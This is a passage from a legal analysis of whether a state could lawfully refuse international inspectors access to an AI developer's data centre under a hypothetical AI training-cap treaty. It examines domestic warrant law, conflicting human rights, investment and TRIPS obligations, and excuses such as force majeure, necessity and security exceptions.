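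The need for evidence is likely to cause more delay than the court procedure. A foreign government may base its suspicion on an intelligence source that it does not want to reveal to an American judge. The Act requires officials to give the judge the evidence or reasons that the requesting state supplied, but it cannot make that state supply enough. The Act also sets no deadline for the judge to rule on a challenge inspection.

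State A would still have time to get a warrant within its 72 hours if it had prepared the paperwork and put a judge on call. The MIRI draft's 24 hours would leave much less time. The American Act gives the government about six hours to notify a company of a routine inspection. If officials had the same six hours under the MIRI draft, and the company had another six to answer, officials would have about 12 hours left to get a warrant and bring the inspectors inside.

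### China's controls on giving records to foreigners

Chinese law gives officials wide access to companies but restricts what foreigners may receive. Article 36 of the Data Security Law of 2021 bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. It also requires the authorities to handle foreign requests under any relevant treaty, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. It is unclear whether an international inspectorate would count as a law enforcement agency, so a cautious company would ask for approval.

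China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, is broader. State secrets can include information about science, technology and economic development, and passing them to foreigners without approval can be a crime. Because officials decide what is secret, they could classify F's training records after an inspectorate asked for them, and the inspectorate would have no independent way to check whether the decision was justified.

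The best-documented conflict over these laws concerned accountants. Since 2002, American law has required the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect firms, including foreign ones, that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. For years China blocked full inspections of firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing sovereignty and state secrets. The auditors' working papers contained detailed information about their clients, some of which were state-owned.

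Congress responded in December 2020 with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The act barred a company's shares from trading in the United States if a foreign authority's position prevented the board from inspecting the company's auditor for three consecutive years. In December 2021 the board determined that it could not fully inspect audit firms in mainland China or Hong Kong, which put well over 100 listed companies at risk of a trading ban.

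The two sides reached an agreement in August 2022 that let the board choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete working papers and interview the auditors. Inspectors could read some sensitive information but not copy it. China's securities regulator emphasised instead that documents would pass through Chinese officials, who would also assist with the interviews. That autumn more than 30 American staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting two firms, and in December the board withdrew its determination.

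The board does not appear to have issued a new determination since, but it can whenever China obstructs its work. Congress has also shortened the period before a trading ban from three years to two, so China remains under pressure.

China had never promised the United States access to its auditors, so its earlier refusals broke no treaty duty, and the dispute proves nothing about Article 27. But it does show how flexible the secrecy rules could be. China's main laws prohibited disclosure without approval, which the government could give once it wanted its companies to keep their American listings. In 2023 it also dropped a rule that Chinese regulators should lead on-site inspections of auditors. If China joined an AI agreement, it would struggle to argue that its law prevented access when its own officials could give the permission the law required.

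An AI inspectorate would have less leverage than the American board did, because a developer with plenty of domestic capital might not care about being listed on a foreign stock exchange. Letting inspectors read papers without copying them could work for a training log, but they would have to run a model to check its capabilities.

### What officials could do at an AI developer today

In late 2026, American officials can enter an AI developer's premises with its consent, and the federal government already tests some models under voluntary agreements. If the company refuses, officials' powers cover only some cases. Police can search with a criminal warrant, but exceeding an international cap on training would not be a crime until Congress made it one. Regulators can demand documents when they investigate matters such as consumer deception. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large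 developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not set up a system of international inspections.

The Defense Production Act, a 1950 US law that Congress renews periodically, has given presidents power to demand information and inspect premises to administer it. A 2023 order by President Biden used the act to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. No federal statute appears to let officials bring foreign inspectors into an unwilling company's data centre to check compliance with an AI agreement.

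Even if federal officials obtained F's code, they would need legal authority to pass it on, because a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without that authority commits a crime. Export rules also treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which may need a licence.

Chinese officials have more direct powers. Under the 2023 rules on generative AI, a company that offers such services to the public must cooperate with inspections, explain its training data and algorithms, and provide technical support, while officials must keep commercial secrets confidential. The rules do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public, although the security services have separate powers to demand data. Foreign inspectors would still need permission to see the material.

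An American implementing statute could copy much of the 1998 Act. The new statute should require operators and their cloud providers to admit inspectors and preserve records, and require judges to rule on warrants within hours. For routine visits, a neutral selection plan should be enough to justify the warrant. If Congress wanted to rely on criminal warrants for visits based on suspicion, it would need to make the underlying violation a crime. For these visits, the agreement should also require the requesting state to supply evidence that a judge can use.

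The statute would also have to authorise disclosure to the inspectorate, adjust the export rules, and provide compensation for companies whose secrets inspectors leak. Penalties would need to rise with a company's revenue. If Congress wanted a presidential veto, negotiators would first have to include it in the agreement, because a president who used a veto that existed only in American law would put the United States in breach.

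China would need fewer new powers of entry, but it would have to approve disclosures to inspectors in advance and stop officials from classifying records as state secrets after inspectors had requested them. It would also have to extend its inspection rules to models still in training. Both countries would need staff as well as laws. When the American chemical regulations finally came out, the Commerce Department planned to host only one inspection team at a time, citing a shortage of money and staff.

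## What if the company's rights come from international law?

A law that lets State A's officials bring inspectors into Company F's data centre could put A in breach of another treaty. F may have rights under a human rights convention, an investment treaty or world trade rules, all of which can bind A under international law. If A cites one of these, the inspectorate cannot rely on Article 27 of the Vienna Convention in reply, because that article only bars a state from using its domestic law to justify breaching a treaty.

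A's position would be stronger than it was with the injunction, but a conflicting treaty is not one of the six excuses in the Articles on State Responsibility. A state that has made incompatible promises to two other states is responsible for whichever one it breaks. A would therefore need to show first that F's right prevents an inspection, and then either that the AI agreement, read together with the other treaty, did not require the visit or that the other treaty takes priority.

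### Searches of companies in Europe

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects everyone's "home" and "correspondence". In *Société Colas Est and Others v. France* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights extended this protection to companies' offices. In November 1985, French competition inspectors had raided 56 companies at once, looking for evidence of collusion over roadworks contracts, and had taken several thousand documents. Three of the companies, which were later fined, complained that no judge had approved the searches.

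The court accepted that French law authorised the raids and that the risk of evidence disappearing justified their scale. France lost because its law had too few safeguards. Officials alone decided the number, length and scope of inspections. They had no warrant, and no senior police officer was present.

Norway won a similar case even though its tax auditors wanted far more material than they needed. In March 2004 they asked a holding company in Bergen for a copy of everything on a server it shared with other companies. The company offered access to the server, but both it and the server's owner refused to supply a full copy. The two sides compromised on a backup tape, which stayed sealed while the companies complained. The tape held 112,316 files, including employees' private emails, and only a small part concerned the company under audit.

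In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Bernh Larsen Holding AS and Others v. Norway* (2013), five of the seven judges found no violation, even though the copying lacked prior approval from a judge. The company had received a year's notice of the audit, and its representatives could be present when officials opened the tape. The tax office had to return irrelevant documents and destroy its copy after the review. The majority also thought the companies had partly caused the problem by mixing their files on one server. The two dissenting judges said that an on-site inspection would have served the same purpose and that copying everything was merely more convenient.

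*Bernh Larsen* would help A if F's computing records were mixed with its customers' records on shared machines. However, the Norwegian auditors had no power to use force, whereas A might have to send police into F's premises. That would be closer to *Colas Est*, so A would be wise to get a warrant. Neither judgment gives a company the right to refuse a search that has a legal basis, a good reason and adequate safeguards.

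Such safeguards can take years. The Norwegian authorities held the tape for almost six years, repeatedly agreeing to postpone their review while the companies litigated. An AI inspectorate could not wait that long to learn whether a training run had exceeded the cap. A would need a procedure that let a judge hear F's objections within the 72 hours, or let inspectors see urgent evidence while the judge considered the rest.

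A also could not avoid its human rights duties by saying that the AI agreement required the search. Ireland made a similar argument after European rules implementing United Nations sanctions required it to impound an aircraft leased by the Turkish company Bosphorus. In 2005 the European Court held that a state remains responsible under the convention when it carries out its other international obligations. But it presumed that Ireland had complied with the convention, because the European Community protected rights to an equivalent standard. The court might not presume the same of A if the AI inspectorate had no procedure for handling companies' complaints.

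This protection is mostly European. The United States and China are not parties to the European convention. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised in 2016 that companies do not hold rights of their own under the American Convention on Human Rights.

### Disclosure as expropriation

Investment treaties protect people and companies that invest in a foreign state, and most let them sue that state's government before arbitrators. Many define "investment" to include intellectual property and know-how, which would probably cover F's code if F had a foreign owner. But these treaties usually allow expropriation if it serves a public purpose, does not discriminate, follows due process and comes with compensation.

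If A seized F's model weights for its own use, it would probably have to pay for them. If A instead showed F's code to inspectors, F would still own and use the code, so it would have to prove an indirect expropriation, meaning that the disclosure had destroyed all or most of the value of its investment. This would be hard if two inspectors had read the files on F's premises and kept them confidential. F would have a much better case if the code had reached a competitor.

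Investors can also complain of unfair treatment without having to show that their investment lost most of its value. F might have a claim if A had promised in a contract that no foreigner would see F's code, or if A sent inspectors to F while steering them away from a domestic rival.

In a pending case against Canada, three Americans are claiming US$534.4 million over the disclosure of their company's data. The company, Geophysical Service Incorporated, carried out seismic surveys off Canada's coasts and licensed the results to oil and gas companies. UNCTAD's *Einarsson v. Canada* summarises the owners' complaint that the government gave the data to third parties without compensating the company. A tribunal heard the case in March 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Theodore David Einarsson, Harold Paul Einarsson and Russell John Einarsson*, but no award appears to have followed.

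*Einarsson v Canada and Data as Asset in Investor-State Dispute Settlement* (Lachmann, 2023) treats the status of data as the most novel substantive issue in the dispute. Canada denies any breach and argues in its *Counter-Memorial on Jurisdiction, Merits and Damages* (2023) that the company joined the disclosure system voluntarily and that other countries have similar systems.

Who receives the data may matter a great deal. Peramatukorn (2022), in *Potential Expropriation Claims Against Data Sharing Requirements*, separately considers what would change if Canada had disclosed nothing, or had shared the data only between government bodies. An AI inspectorate is neither part of A's government nor a competitor of F. If the inspectors were officials of a rival government with its own AI developers, F could more plausibly argue that disclosure had destroyed the secret.

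Governments usually answer expropriation claims with the regulatory-powers doctrine, under which a state does not have to pay for every loss that ordinary regulation causes. In *Methanex v. United States* (2005), a Canadian methanol producer challenged California's ban on a petrol additive. The tribunal held that non-discriminatory regulation for a public purpose, adopted with due process, is generally not expropriation unless the government had given the investor specific commitments. Another tribunal used similar reasoning in 2016 to reject Philip Morris's claim over Uruguay's cigarette-packaging rules. A law that opened every large data centre to inspectors would fit this doctrine well.

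The doctrine has limits, though. Costa Rica took a large coastal estate in 1978 to add to a national park, and in 2000 a tribunal awarded its mostly American owners $16 million but did not order Costa Rica to return the land. The tribunal held that protecting the environment was a legitimate purpose but did not remove the duty to pay, even though Costa Rica's environmental obligations came from international law. By the same reasoning, the AI agreement would not let A keep F's weights for free.

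### Trade secrets under TRIPS

The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers the TRIPS agreement, which sets minimum standards for intellectual property. Article 39 protects secret information if it has commercial value because it is secret and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. F's training code probably meets these conditions.

However, Article 39 only requires that companies be able to prevent others from acquiring or using their information "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". The agreement's examples are breach of contract, breach of confidence and inducing someone to commit either. An inspector who sold F's code to a competitor would clearly be acting dishonestly. It is much harder to call an inspector dishonest for reading the code under a treaty and keeping it confidential.

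Another paragraph of Article 39 covers data that companies give to governments, but only test results for new medicines and agricultural chemicals. Even then, a government may disclose the data where necessary to protect the public. Article 43 of TRIPS also requires that judges be able to order one side in a lawsuit to produce evidence the other needs, even if it contains secrets, with conditions to protect confidential information where appropriate.

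If an inspection did breach Article 39, A might rely on the security exception in Article 73. This lets a member take action that it "considers necessary" for its essential security interests, but only in listed circumstances. These include action relating to nuclear materials or military supplies, and action taken during war or another emergency in international relations. Routine inspections of civilian data centres do not obviously fit any of them.

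A WTO panel examined the exception in 2020, in a case Qatar brought against Saudi Arabia over pirated sports broadcasts. The panel accepted that the breakdown in relations between the two countries was an emergency. It held that the emergency justified measures that kept a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers, but not Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute the pirates, because that failure had no real connection to the emergency. A would similarly have to explain how refusing the inspection related to the danger it cited.

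Article 73 also allows a member to withhold information for security reasons, but only from demands made under TRIPS, so A could not use it to refuse a demand under the AI agreement. F cannot bring a WTO case itself, so its home state would have to. A ruling against A would normally require A to change its measure, not pay F for past losses.

### When two treaties conflict

Lawyers first try to find an interpretation that lets a state comply with both treaties. Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take into account "any relevant rules of international law applicable in the relations between the parties". In 2006, the International Law Commission drew from the general law the broader principle that when several rules bear on the same issue, lawyers should read them as compatible obligations as far as possible.

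Under that approach, a European state that owes inspectors access within 72 hours can require them to wait while a judge considers a warrant, as long as the judge decides within that time. It can also insist that the inspectors handle employees' private messages carefully. But the state cannot use interpretation to refuse access it has promised.

The word "parties" creates a further difficulty, because a WTO panel in a 2006 dispute over genetically modified crops read it to mean all the parties to the treaty being interpreted. On that reading, A could not use the European Convention on Human Rights to interpret an AI agreement that included China, but it could use TRIPS if every party was a WTO member. Many lawyers find this reading too strict, because the more states join a treaty, the fewer outside rules they are all likely to share.

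If the two treaties cannot be reconciled, one may take priority. *Article 30. Application of successive treaties relating to the same subject matter*, a commentary on the Vienna Convention, explains that international law has no comprehensive hierarchy of rules because it has no central legislator. Article 30 partly fills this gap. If the same states are parties to two treaties on the same subject, the earlier one applies only where it is compatible with the later one. A treaty can also specify that another prevails.

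The later-treaty rule often fails to resolve the conflict when the two treaties have different parties. Suppose States A and C have joined the AI agreement, and A also has an investment treaty with State B, which has not joined. Under Article 30, the AI agreement governs relations between A and C, and the investment treaty still governs relations between A and B. C can insist on the inspection, and B's investors can insist on compensation. If the two demands were incompatible, A would have to breach one treaty and accept responsibility for the breach.

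Even if B joined both treaties, arbitrators might not agree that the treaties cover the same subject. After Slovakia restricted the profits of private health insurers, it argued that its membership of the European Union had displaced an older investment treaty with the Netherlands. A tribunal rejected that argument in 2010, partly because the treaties did not have the same subject matter. A and B could reduce this risk by putting a priority clause in the AI agreement and formally agreeing how to interpret their investment treaty.

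The clearest rule of priority is Article 103 of the UN Charter, under which a member's Charter obligations, including its duty to carry out binding Security Council decisions, prevail over its obligations under any other treaty. In 2002 the Council ordered Iraq to give weapons inspectors "immediate, unimpeded, unconditional, and unrestricted access" to sites and records. If the Council gave A a similar order, A could not cite an investment treaty as a reason to refuse. TRIPS also exempts action a state takes to meet its Charter obligations on peace and security.

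F might still get a court hearing. Switzerland had moved to confiscate the assets of an Iraqi businessman, Khalaf Al-Dulimi, and a company he ran, to comply with a Security Council resolution on Saddam Hussein's former associates. In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights held that the Swiss courts should have checked whether the listing was arbitrary, because the resolution did not clearly exclude such a check. A court in A could also check whether the Council's order covered F, but it could not decide that trade secrecy mattered more than the order.

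The AI agreement would not gain this priority just because it concerned international security. The Security Council would have to adopt a binding decision, which either the United States or China could veto.

### Paraguay and the German landowner

In *Sawhoyamaxa Indigenous Community v. Paraguay* (2006), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights dealt with a government that faced competing claims under two treaties. The community had lost its traditional land in the Chaco and had been trying to recover it since the early 1990s. The land belonged to companies whose German owner refused to sell. Many members were living beside a road, without adequate food or medical care.

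Paraguay argued, among other things, that an investment treaty with Germany protected the landowner. The court rejected this, partly because Paraguay itself said the treaty allowed expropriation for a public purpose. Paraguay could therefore have returned the land to the community and compensated the owner. The court added that states must apply commercial treaties in ways compatible with the American Convention, which it described as in a class of its own because it creates rights for individuals and does not depend entirely on reciprocity between states.

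This second reason is of little use to an AI inspectorate, because an AI agreement would depend heavily on reciprocity, with each party opening its data centres in return for access to the others'. The first reason applies more directly. If an investment treaty allowed A to act and pay compensation, A cannot say that the treaty stopped it from acting.

The court left Paraguay to decide whether the community's property rights outweighed the owner's. It allowed Paraguay to provide other land of equal size and quality if the government had objective reasons for being unable to return the original, but private ownership alone was not a sufficient reason. Paraguay passed a law expropriating the land in 2014, eight years after the judgment.

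Investment treaties can still deter governments. Both ENDS's *Rights for people, rules for corporations* describes another Paraguayan dispute, in which the Senate refused to expropriate German-owned land because it believed this would violate the same treaty. Police repeatedly expelled the families living there before a settlement let them stay. The Senate's legal argument was doubtful if the treaty allowed expropriation with compensation, but it still delayed the settlement.

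### When a company's rights might stop an inspection

In most of these cases, the company's right entitles it to safeguards or compensation, not a veto, so A can usually respect the right and still admit the inspectors. The argument that A can do both is weakest when A has not prepared. If A is a party to the European convention and its law lacks adequate safeguards for company searches, *Colas Est* suggests that forcing entry would violate F's rights. A's two international duties would then conflict when the inspectors arrived. But A could have avoided the conflict by passing a suitable law, so the inspectorate would have good reason to hold A responsible for not passing one.

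International arbitrators can also order a government to suspend or limit a measure before they decide a case. NAFTA, the trade agreement behind the Canadian seismic claim, barred tribunals from blocking the measure being challenged, but other treaties are less restrictive. In 2010, a tribunal ordered Bolivia to suspend criminal proceedings related to an investment dispute. Under the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce's rules, an emergency arbitrator normally has five days to decide. In 2015, one ordered Ukraine to limit the royalties it charged a British-owned gas producer.

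An arbitrator could plausibly order A to keep F's code away from inspectors, because money is a poor remedy for a leaked secret. The order would not bind the inspectorate, which would not be a party to the arbitration, and a well-advised arbitrator might restrict only the copying of the code. But if A obeyed a broader order, it could miss its deadline under the AI agreement.

The cost of compensation might also amount to a veto. If F's code were worth $2 billion and an inspection had a 1 in 200 chance of leaking it, the expected loss would be $10 million. A large country could accept that risk, but a small country with an annual budget of $5 billion could not easily pay a $2 billion award, however unlikely the award was.

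Individuals have stronger privacy claims than companies. F's records might contain medical questions or private conversations that users had typed into its models. In *Bernh Larsen*, the European Court did not decide whether the copying had interfered with anyone's private life, because no employee had complained, but it did take into account the companies' interest in protecting their staff. If inspectors needed only to know how much computing a job had used, A could reasonably refuse to hand over millions of conversations, but it would still have to supply the computing records with the conversations removed.

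### If Company F has a foreign owner

Suppose F's parent company has its seat in B, and B's investment treaty with A protects know-how. A tells the inspectorate that admitting inspectors would expropriate B's investor. The inspectorate should ask A which provision forbids the visit. If the treaty contains only the usual conditions for expropriation, A may have to pay F but has no ground for refusing access.

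Much of the inspection, such as counting chips and reading electricity meters, would not raise a serious claim for compensation. A could offer to let inspectors read the code under supervision without copying it, which would protect F and reduce what A might later owe.

F would probably not have an ordinary tribunal in place before the 72 hours ended, since many investment treaties require months of notice or negotiation first. If F went to an emergency arbitrator, A could ask for an order that barred copying but let the inspectors in. Until an arbitrator issued an order, A could not say that arbitration prevented the visit.

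An AI agreement between the United States and China would raise fewer of these claims directly, because the two countries have no bilateral investment treaty. A company might be protected through a subsidiary in a third country, but it could not safely arrange this after a dispute became foreseeable. Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company before challenging Australia's plain-packaging law, and in 2015 a tribunal dismissed the case as an abuse of rights. If F moved its ownership to B only after A had announced the inspection, its claim would probably fail for the same reason.

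## Can impossibility, necessity or national security excuse the refusal?

Even if State A owed inspectors access and no other treaty conflicted with that duty, international law might still excuse its refusal. Of the six excuses in the Articles on State Responsibility, force majeure and necessity are the most relevant. Consent, self-defence and countermeasures depend on what another state has agreed to or done, and distress covers only officials acting to save lives. State A might also argue that the AI agreement no longer binds it, or rely on a security exception if the agreement contains one.

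### Force majeure

Under Article 23, a state must show that an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond its control, made performance materially impossible. The International Law Commission explains that a force is irresistible if the state could not avoid or oppose it by its own means. An event does not count as unforeseen if the state could easily have foreseen it. The Commission's examples include earthquakes, floods, insurgents seizing part of the country, and another state's army devastating an area. Iran said roughly the last of these had happened at its bombed nuclear sites.

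A's injunction does not qualify under Article 23, because the event must be beyond the control of the whole state, not just its foreign ministry, and the judge is part of the state. An arbitral tribunal rejected a similar plea from Burundi in a dispute with a Libyan state investment company, because the supposed impossibility was "the result of a unilateral decision of that State". A constitutional rule that stops ministers from overruling judges would make performance more difficult, but not impossible.

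If Company F had locked its doors, A would have an even weaker plea. Losing control of a province to rebels can be force majeure, but F is a company at a known address, and A could use its police to get the inspectors in.

The leading case on the difference between difficulty and impossibility began in July 1985, when French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour, killing a photographer. New Zealand convicted two of the agents, Major Alain Mafart and Captain Dominique Prieur. Under a 1986 settlement, it handed them over to France, which promised to keep them on the Pacific island of Hao for three years and not to remove them without New Zealand's consent. France flew Mafart to Paris for medical treatment in December 1987 and did not send him back. It removed Prieur the following May, when she was pregnant and her father was dying, and did not send her back either.

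The tribunal in *Rainbow Warrior (New Zealand v. France)* (1990) held that force majeure requires "absolute and material impossibility", and that performance being more burdensome is not enough. A majority accepted that distress excused Mafart's removal, but France still broke its promise by failing to return him once the emergency was over. The tribunal found no excuse for Prieur's removal. If a fire broke out in F's data centre, A could similarly keep the inspectors outside for their safety, but it would have to admit them once the fire was out.

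A state has its strongest case for force majeure when a company wipes its servers without warning. Suppose that an hour after the inspectorate's request, before anyone in government has spoken to F, an engineer there erases the computing records and every backup, so nobody can produce them. A tribunal accepted a comparable plea from Greece, which had requisitioned a French company's lighthouse in 1915 and could not give it back because enemy action had destroyed it.

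A's force majeure plea would depend on whether A had reason to expect the deletion. In the worked case it did, because a company that goes to court to keep its code secret might well destroy evidence. Article 23 also bars the plea if the state's own conduct caused the situation. According to the Commission, a minor contribution made in good faith does not bar it, but a substantial one does, so A's plea could fail if A had never required companies to keep copies elsewhere. If A had promised in the AI agreement to preserve the records, it might also have accepted the risk of losing them, which would bar the plea too. Force majeure would excuse A only for the missing records. A would still have to open the building, because the chips and electricity meters would still be there.

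### Necessity

A state pleads necessity when it could perform its obligation but says that doing so would be disastrous. Under Article 25, breaking the obligation must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and the breach must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other states. The plea also fails if the state contributed to the situation or if the obligation excludes necessity.

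The main authority on necessity is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work on its part in 1989, fearing damage to wetlands and to Budapest's drinking water. The Court accepted that protecting the environment could be an essential interest, but it found no grave and imminent peril because the dangers Hungary described were uncertain or far in the future. Hungary could also have dealt with them in other ways, such as purifying the water or adding gravel to the riverbed, even if these cost more. The Court found that Hungary had helped to create the situation, having asked for the work to go faster only months before stopping it. It added that a state is "not the sole judge" of whether it has met the conditions for necessity.

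States have occasionally acted on something like necessity without objection. In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall and leaked oil towards the English coast. Britain tried other remedies, then bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no other government protested. The peril was not speculative, since oil was already in the water.

A's best argument from necessity would concern theft. Suppose F's model can find weaknesses in the software that runs power grids, and A fears that an inspector will steal the weights for a foreign intelligence service. Keeping such a model from a hostile state could plausibly be an essential interest, and the harm could be grave. A would find it harder to show that the harm is imminent. The Commission requires objective evidence of the peril, so a general fear that inspectors may be spies is not enough. Some uncertainty about the future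 does not defeat the plea, however.

Even with good evidence, A would have to show that refusing the visit was the only way to prevent the theft. That claim usually fails if the inspectorate offered managed access or A could have offered it. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up 2 terabytes and would take about 44 hours to copy over a connection of 100 megabits per second. A could search the inspectors for storage devices, disconnect the machine they use and watch them work. These measures might be expensive and inconvenient, but the expense of water treatment did not excuse Hungary, and A would face the same difficulty.

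A training method is harder to protect in this way, since an inspector might memorize it. But A could offer to let the inspectors count chips and check the job records without seeing the code. If A learned the night before the visit that one inspector worked for a spy agency, it could ask for a replacement. Necessity might then excuse a delay of a day or two, but it would not excuse an open-ended refusal.

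The other parties also have an essential interest at stake. If they joined the AI agreement because they feared that someone would secretly train a dangerous model, a refusal leaves them exposed to that danger. They could also argue that the negotiators knew about espionage and had already decided how much of that risk to accept. The Commission says that necessity does not cover conduct that the treaty's obligations regulate, so detailed confidentiality rules would make it hard for A to plead necessity.

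### Ending or suspending the treaty

Force majeure and necessity leave the treaty in force. Articles 61 and 62 of the Vienna Convention let a state end or suspend its participation, though A would then lose its own right to inspect others.

Article 61 lets a state end a treaty when an object indispensable to performing it has permanently disappeared or been destroyed. If the loss is temporary, the state can only suspend the treaty. An agreement to share a single reservoir's water might end this way if the dam collapsed. F's data centre is not indispensable, because the AI agreement covers every large data centre in A and would survive even if F's burned down. Governments at the Vienna conference considered extending the article to cases such as a state unable to make payments because of serious financial difficulties, but they kept the narrower rule. A state also cannot rely on an impossibility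 that results from its own breach.

Under Article 62, a state can invoke a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the original circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the extent of their remaining obligations. Hungary also made this argument, citing the end of communism, the project's declining profitability and advances in environmental knowledge. The Court rejected it, partly because the treaty allowed the parties to adjust the project as conditions changed.

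A new government, or a sharp rise in the value of F's code, would not meet these conditions, because opening a data centre to inspectors would take the same effort as before. A would have a better argument if falling prices greatly increased the number of sites open to inspection. If the price of computing power halved every two years, a cluster at the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold would cost about $16,000 after a decade, down from $500,000, and inspectors might have a right to enter thousands of ordinary offices. That could transform the extent of A's duty. But negotiators would expect computers to get cheaper, so A would struggle to show that the change was unforeseen. The parties could avoid the problem by agreeing on a threshold they can revise.

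Neither article would help A within 72 hours in any case. Under Article 65 of the Vienna Convention, a state that wants to end or suspend a treaty on these grounds must notify the other parties and normally give them at least three months to object.

### Security exceptions

Many treaties contain a security exception, which lets a party do what the treaty otherwise forbids if its essential security requires it. Argentina relied on both such an exception and the separate defence of necessity after foreign investors sued over the emergency measures it took in its financial crisis of 2001–2002. The tribunal in *CMS v. Argentina* (2005) rejected both pleas, treating the exception as if it had the same strict conditions as necessity. In 2007 a review committee criticised this as an error of law, although it left most of the award in place. The committee reasoned that a state has not breached the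 treaty if the exception applies, whereas necessity matters only once there is a breach to excuse.

A state cannot assume that every treaty has such an exception. In an advisory opinion on Israel's obligations in the occupied Palestinian territory, published by the United Nations (2025), the International Court said that protecting security interests is "not a free-standing exception" and that any limit on a state's obligations must rest on a specific rule. The Court was discussing humanitarian law, which already makes some allowance for security, so the statement does not automatically extend to other treaties. But the same approach would suit an AI agreement, because its inspection rules would also reflect a bargain about security. The agreement A signed has no such exception, and A could not create one by citing "national security" in its letter.

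If the agreement has an exception, much depends on whether it says "necessary" or "which it considers necessary". The International Court drew this distinction in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had mined Nicaragua's harbours and imposed a trade embargo, and the two countries' 1956 commercial treaty allowed measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests. Because the treaty said only "necessary", the Court held that it could decide for itself whether the measures met that test. It found that neither the mining nor the embargo did. On the embargo, it reasoned that the United States had been criticising the same Nicaraguan policies for four years, and there was no evidence that they had become a threat to its essential security when the embargo began.

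The Court contrasted that treaty with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), whose exception, like the later one in TRIPS, covers action a member "considers necessary". Governments have long disagreed about whether those words make the exception self-judging, meaning that a state's own decision settles the matter. No WTO panel interpreted the exception until 2019 (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025, *International Trade Law Through the Cases*).

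That first ruling, the WTO's *Russia* (2019), concerned restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia by road and rail to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia argued that the panel had no power to review its security claim, but the panel held that it could decide for itself whether there was a war or "other emergency in international relations", as the exception requires. It also held that a state must act in good faith and explain its security interest well enough to show that it is genuine. The explanation must be more specific the further the emergency is from armed conflict.

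The panel then asked only whether the measures were so unrelated to the emergency that Russia could not plausibly have taken them to protect its security. Once they passed that test, Russia could decide for itself whether they were necessary. Russia won, although its explanation was so vague that the panel called it "minimally satisfactory". This review can expose an obvious pretext, but it leaves a state much more freedom than Hungary had under the rules on necessity.

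The International Court applied a similar standard in the dispute over the French criminal file. The treaty let a state refuse assistance it considered likely to harm its security or other essential interests. The Court said this gave France very wide discretion, subject to good faith, and accepted the investigating judge's concern about intelligence material in the file.

The United States rejects even this limited review in trade cases. Every WTO panel that has considered the question has ruled against the US position, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*. In March 2026 the US trade representative's office tried to change the rule by agreement. Its *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) calls for an official interpretation of the security exceptions by all members. Under the text quoted in *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals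 on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026), a panel would only note that a state had invoked the exception, without reviewing whether the exception applied. The wider reform talks stalled at that month's ministerial conference in Yaoundé and went back to Geneva, Lokmat Times reported.

The United States argues that no government will withdraw a measure it considers essential to its security because a trade panel tells it to. That is probably true of the most serious measures. But Naidu (2026), in *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform*, warns that a security exception without review would create a "zone of immunity for industrial policy" that most developing countries could not use. Under such an exception, a government could protect its leading AI company from foreign competition by claiming that national security required it.

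### Turning a trade secret into a security secret

F's training code begins as a commercial secret, but A can change its legal status by classifying it, restricting its export or declaring F part of the defence industry. The US Atomic Energy Act, for example, already restricts information about designing nuclear weapons from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government. A legislature could adopt the same rule for the weights of advanced models.

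The classification would still be internal law, so it would help A only if the AI agreement had a security exception. A would then be defending its own security rather than F's profits, and the inspectorate would have to question A's judgment about what its defence requires.

For frontier AI, governments are most likely to plead national security, because the plea will often be partly true. A model that helps engineers find flaws in software can also help attackers, and the methods that give F a lead over its competitors may also give A a lead over its rivals. The plea is also easier to defend at home than a company's wish for secrecy, and hardly anyone can review it if the exception is self-judging. Officials might even break their own secrecy laws by explaining the danger in detail.

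The plea is weak because the parties knew of this risk when they signed. States would negotiate an AI agreement because they already regarded advanced AI as a security matter, so the ordinary risk of showing it to foreigners cannot be a new emergency. The 2019 panel gave the example of a state that escapes its trade obligations by "re-labelling" trade interests as security interests. An inspectorate could look for signs of the same thing by checking whether A classified the code before or after the request, whether F had already shown it to foreign employees or investors, and whether A turned to national security only after an argument from trade secrecy failed.

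As with trade secrecy, a genuine security claim might cover F's code but not the number of chips in the building, especially if A had already declared that number to the inspectorate. Under the panel's approach, A might be allowed to withhold the code but still have to admit the inspectors.

Drafters should be especially careful about copying the GATT's security exception. Like the TRIPS exception, it lets a member withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests, even without an emergency. That does limited damage in a trade treaty, which is mostly about tariffs and market access, but the purpose of an inspection is to obtain information. A party to an AI agreement with the same clause could refuse almost any request, and the inspectorate could challenge the refusal only for bad faith.

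A narrower exception might list certain military sites in advance and require other evidence about them. The United States has a broader one in its Additional Protocol with the IAEA, which excludes activities of "direct national security significance". Other governments could tolerate this because the NPT already allows the United States to have nuclear weapons, so the inspections did not have to prove that it had none. But if an AI agreement capped every party's training, an exempt military base would be the obvious place to exceed the cap.

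## What follows when the excuse fails?

If the injunction does not justify State A's refusal, no treaty clause covers Company F's code, and the visit was possible, then all of A's arguments fail. The inspectorate can then find that A breached its duty to give access, but it cannot yet find that F exceeded the limit on training, because no inspector has seen the records of what F's computers did.

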